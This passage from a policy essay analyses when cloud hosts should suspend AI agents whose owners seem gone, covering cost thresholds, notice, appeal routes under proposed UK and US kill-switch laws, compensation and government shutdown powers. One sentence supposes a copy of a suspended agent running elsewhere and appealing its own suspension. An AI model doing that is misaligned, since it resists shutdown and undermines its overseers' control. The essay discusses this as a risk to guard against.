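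H is the average damage, not the worst case. An agent with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $500,000 of damage has an H of $5,000, so in the middle row the host needs to be 91% sure, not 9%. A host that uses the worst case as H, ignoring how unlikely it is, will suspend far too many customers.

In the earlier hypothetical, 8.3% of the accounts flagged by the automatic test were ownerless, just short of even the 9% threshold. After an unanswered email, the share rose to 64%, which is enough to justify suspending an agent that threatens $50,000 of harm but not one that threatens $5,000.

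### What the rule leaves out

Outsiders may depend on an agent whether or not anyone is in charge of it. If they lose T when it stops, the threshold becomes (C + T) / (C + H). The invented firm's 40 subscribers would lose $2,400 worth of reports. Suppose a wrongful stop would also cost the founders $1,000, and stopping the agent would prevent only $100 of expected damage. The threshold is then above 100%, so even a host that had seen the record of the firm's dissolution should leave the agent running. If the agent instead has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $500,000 of damage, the expected damage is $5,000 and the threshold is 57%, so the same record is enough to justify suspension.

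The rule also treats C as fixed, but it grows each day the agent is off. If the $50,000 comes from a ten-day stop at $5,000 a day, a host that could check and reverse its decision within a day would cut C to $5,000. The threshold for preventing $5,000 of harm would then fall from 91% to 50%, so quick reversal lets a host act on weaker evidence. But most of the damage in Railway's outage came after Google had lifted the suspension. A host should therefore test how long its customers' machines take to restart before it describes suspension as reversible.

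Waiting can be better than either suspending an agent immediately or leaving it running. Suppose a host is 50% sure that an agent is ownerless, a wrongful suspension costs $50,000, and an ownerless agent would do $60,000 of harm if left running. Compared with leaving it running, suspending it today saves $5,000 on average. Now suppose the host instead writes to the customer, waits a week, and suspends the agent only if nobody replies. An ownerless agent would do $5,000 of harm during that week, but if 95% of living owners reply, the host will rarely suspend a living customer's agent by mistake. Waiting then saves $26,250 on average. It remains better than suspending today unless an ownerless agent would do more than $47,500 of harm in that week.

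Finally, the rule is for agents that have not yet done any damage. A host that sees an agent doing damage can usually act under its acceptable use policy without estimating u.

### Notice, reasons and review

Advance notice helps most, because a reply prevents the mistake, but it fails when nobody reads it. Google's help pages have advised customers to make sure its compliance emails do not go to spam, which suggests that some do. A host should therefore not rely on email alone before suspending a customer for being absent.

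Customers also need to know why they have been cut off. During the Railway outage, one customer posted *Railway Needs a Real RCA, Not a Policy Reminder* (RCA means root cause analysis), which asked whether the trigger was billing, abuse, automated enforcement or something else, and said that "Customers should not have to speculate." Absence is an unusually easy reason to contest, because a customer whom the host believes to be dead only has to turn up and show who they are, while one accused of mining cryptocurrency has to prove that they weren't.

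A human reviewer would catch many of the remaining errors. A person would quickly see that Railway, with an account manager and a huge monthly bill, had people in charge of it. Review is manageable if the host emails customers first. In the earlier example of a host with a million accounts, about 1,400 were still flagged after customers had a chance to answer. Checking them all, at half an hour each, would take 700 hours.

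Preserving the data makes the loss temporary instead of permanent, but customers also need access to it during the suspension. In both the Railway and OpenClaw cases, the backups survived, but the customers couldn't use them until the suspension ended. A host could let a verified customer download their files while the agent stays off. That would not weaken the suspension, and it would have spared the OpenClaw user most of their trouble.

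### The British and American appeal routes

Both the shutdown power that MPs proposed in the UK (new clause 12) and the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States include ways to challenge the government. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American bill on 23 July (Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

| | New clause 12 (UK) | AI Kill Switch Act (US) |
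|---|---|---|
| Who can appeal | The operator or provider | The company that received the order |
| First step | Application to the High Court | Petition to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 48 hours |
| Time allowed for a decision | None stated | Five days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| Further step | None stated | Federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order |
| Does an appeal pause the order? | Not stated | The petition does not |
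| Reasons | In a written notice to the operator or provider | In a report to Congress |
| Compensation | The court may order it | None provided |

The British route is more generous, but it covers less than it seems to. In Sobel's text, the written notice and the High Court application apply to the minister's powers to enforce the clause's requirements on operators, but not to the emergency shutdown order. An operator who objected to that order would presumably have to rely on the ordinary law for challenging ministers. If an application did qualify, the judge could confirm, vary or cancel the minister's requirements, or add new ones.

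Under Lieu's bill, a company that petitions at the last moment could wait seven days for a first answer, and may get no reply even then. The order stays in force throughout. At $5,000 a day, a mistake would cost $35,000 before anyone had to review it. There is a good reason not to pause the order, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running simply by filing a form. But an order that takes effect instantly should also be reviewed quickly, and five days is a long time for an official to reread one file. For an agent that is merely ownerless and has harmed nobody, a law could reasonably let a verified customer's appeal lift the suspension at once.

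### Who appeals for a customer who is gone?

Both texts give the right of appeal to the company that runs the system or the data centre, not to the customer. The company may not bother to appeal for a small account.

Under an ordinary contract, the customer can appeal a suspension if the customer still exists. An heir, a liquidator or the Crown may have taken the customer's place, but they will usually want the money and the data, and may not care whether the agent runs again. People who rely on the agent, such as the invented firm's subscribers, do care. A law could let them ask for a suspension to be lifted or delayed without giving them access to the firm's files.

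A suspended agent cannot appeal its suspension, but a second copy running at another host might be able to. The host that suspended the agent should therefore lift the suspension only at the request of a person whose identity it has checked.

If nobody appeals a suspension, that says little about whether the customer is gone, because people in prison or in a coma may be as silent as the dead, at least for a while. A 48-hour limit on appeals is reasonable for a company with lawyers on call but useless to a customer in hospital. The host could instead accept appeals for as long as it keeps the data, which might be years if storage costs $10 a month.

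Counting successful appeals would make hosts look more accurate than they are, because many wrongly suspended customers will never complain. A regulator could pick some suspensions at random and try to trace the customers. If it looked for 200 customers and found 20 alive and still in charge of their agents, at least one in ten of those suspensions was a mistake. People designing such a system, who now have to invent error rates, could use the result instead.

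### Who pays for a mistake

Making the host compensate customers for wrongful suspensions would encourage it to be careful, possibly too careful. In the earlier example of a $25,000 fine for wrongly failing to suspend, a host with no compensation to pay suspended once it was more than 80% sure. If it also had to pay $5,000 for each wrongful suspension, it would wait until it was 93% sure. If it had to pay the customer's full $50,000 loss, it would wait until it was 99% sure, and few cases without a death certificate would reach that level.

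A host that skipped the procedure should pay for the whole loss. One that wrote to the customer, waited, checked the evidence and was still wrong might only have to refund its charges for the time the agent was off. Whoever knowingly sent a false notice could pay the rest, or the state could if it had ordered the suspension. If the state had to pay, officials would have some reason to be sure before giving an order. New clause 12 would encourage such care by letting the High Court award compensation. The American bill has no similar provision.

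In June 2023 Google Cloud offered compensation for the opposite mistake, failing to catch abuse. It promised to reimburse customers of its premium security service for up to $1 million in costs if intruders used their accounts to mine cryptocurrency, as Weiss (2023) reported in Fortune. This shows that a host can set a price for its errors and compensate customers for them. But a host that pays for the abuse it misses and not for wrongful suspensions could end up suspending too many customers.

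A customer whose account is restored may still not get a refund. In the forum post *Resolution for Case 71759080 needed*, a user reports that Google had lifted a suspension but had not answered a request to refund charges caused by a runaway loop in one of Google's own AI tools.

### What the host stands to gain

Lost profit and the fear of being sued can make a host leave a paying ownerless agent alone, but prepaid credit can give it a reason to close the account. If the invented firm's $6,000 of credit is used up normally, its host spends $4,000 on supplying the service and makes $2,000 of profit. If the contract let the host close the account and keep the balance, it would make $6,000 at once. A host with that power would have a strong motive to decide that customers were gone. The law should require it to hold unspent credit, less the cost of storing the data, for whoever inherits the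 account.

Many hosts also compete with their customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell AI agents or the tools for building them, and Google Cloud sells hosting to developers, as Railway does. Nothing in the accounts of the Railway suspension points to a commercial motive, and Google lost business by it. The case shows that an automated system can suspend a customer without taking the host's own financial interest into account. A profit motive protects a customer only if a person who knows what the customer is worth sees the decision before it takes effect.

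Competition between hosts is a weak check on this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market, so a customer who leaves one may well go to another. The customer who left Railway went to Microsoft, and Railway is spreading its databases across AWS and its own machines. If the large hosts shared a mistaken warning about a customer, C would rise considerably.

Evidence from outside the host would limit the effect of these motives. A host can convince itself that a silent customer is gone, or still there, depending on which pays better, but it has much less room to interpret an entry in a company register. Where there is no such entry, someone who is not responsible for the account's revenue should make the decision.

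### Shutdown power without standards

Governments can also misuse a power to suspend, or use it before anyone has agreed on the rules. For example, a US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led the company to withdraw both from everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States, according to vishalsood's personal newsletter, *Foraging*.

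*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein treats the episode as a warning. The department relied on export control law, which it had never before enforced against an AI model in use. The law is unsettled on whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. The government said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past a model's safeguards and produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators, and shared by competing models. There was no independent technical standard for deciding between the two accounts.

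Rozenshtein objects that the government used this power before Congress had written any guardrails, and while openly hostile to the company, but does not conclude that the government should lack such a power. Only days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should have one, with guardrails against arbitrary use. Four months later, the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

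The order concerned a model with many living users, so it is only a partial guide for a host dealing with one abandoned agent, but the same gaps would matter. Without a definition of an unreachable customer, a host and a returning founder could argue about the suspension just as Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued about the weakness, and neither would have a test to settle it. And just as Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, a host may be unable to separate the agent from the rest of the account, in which case it will suspend the whole account.

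Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left three things dangerously unclear: who may use them, what they shut off, and when using them is justified. For unsupervised agents, the answers can be fairly modest. The host could shut off one customer's agent if it had documentary evidence that the customer was gone and had tried and failed to reach anyone else with authority. These answers would be inadequate for a frontier model used by millions, because stopping it by mistake could do far more harm and no single customer's absence could justify stopping it.

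A country's laws can also affect a customer when neither the customer nor the host has any connection to that country. Lawfare summarises Theodore Christakis's argument that European Union rules in effect cut off Microsoft's services to Nayara, an Indian energy company. Christakis calls for new international legal arrangements to prevent such disruptions. If an American host suspended a British founder's agent because of an entry in a third country's register, the founder would similarly struggle to work out where to complain.

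Courts could supply some of the missing discipline, though slowly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware and concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. If private companies do not act voluntarily, it argues, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. It also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. A host, however, can suspend an account in minutes, as Google did to Railway. If an abandoned agent is doing no immediate harm, the host has time to ask a judge first, and a court order would protect the host if the customer came back. But if the agent is spending $6,500 a day, the host would have to act first and let the court review the decision afterwards.
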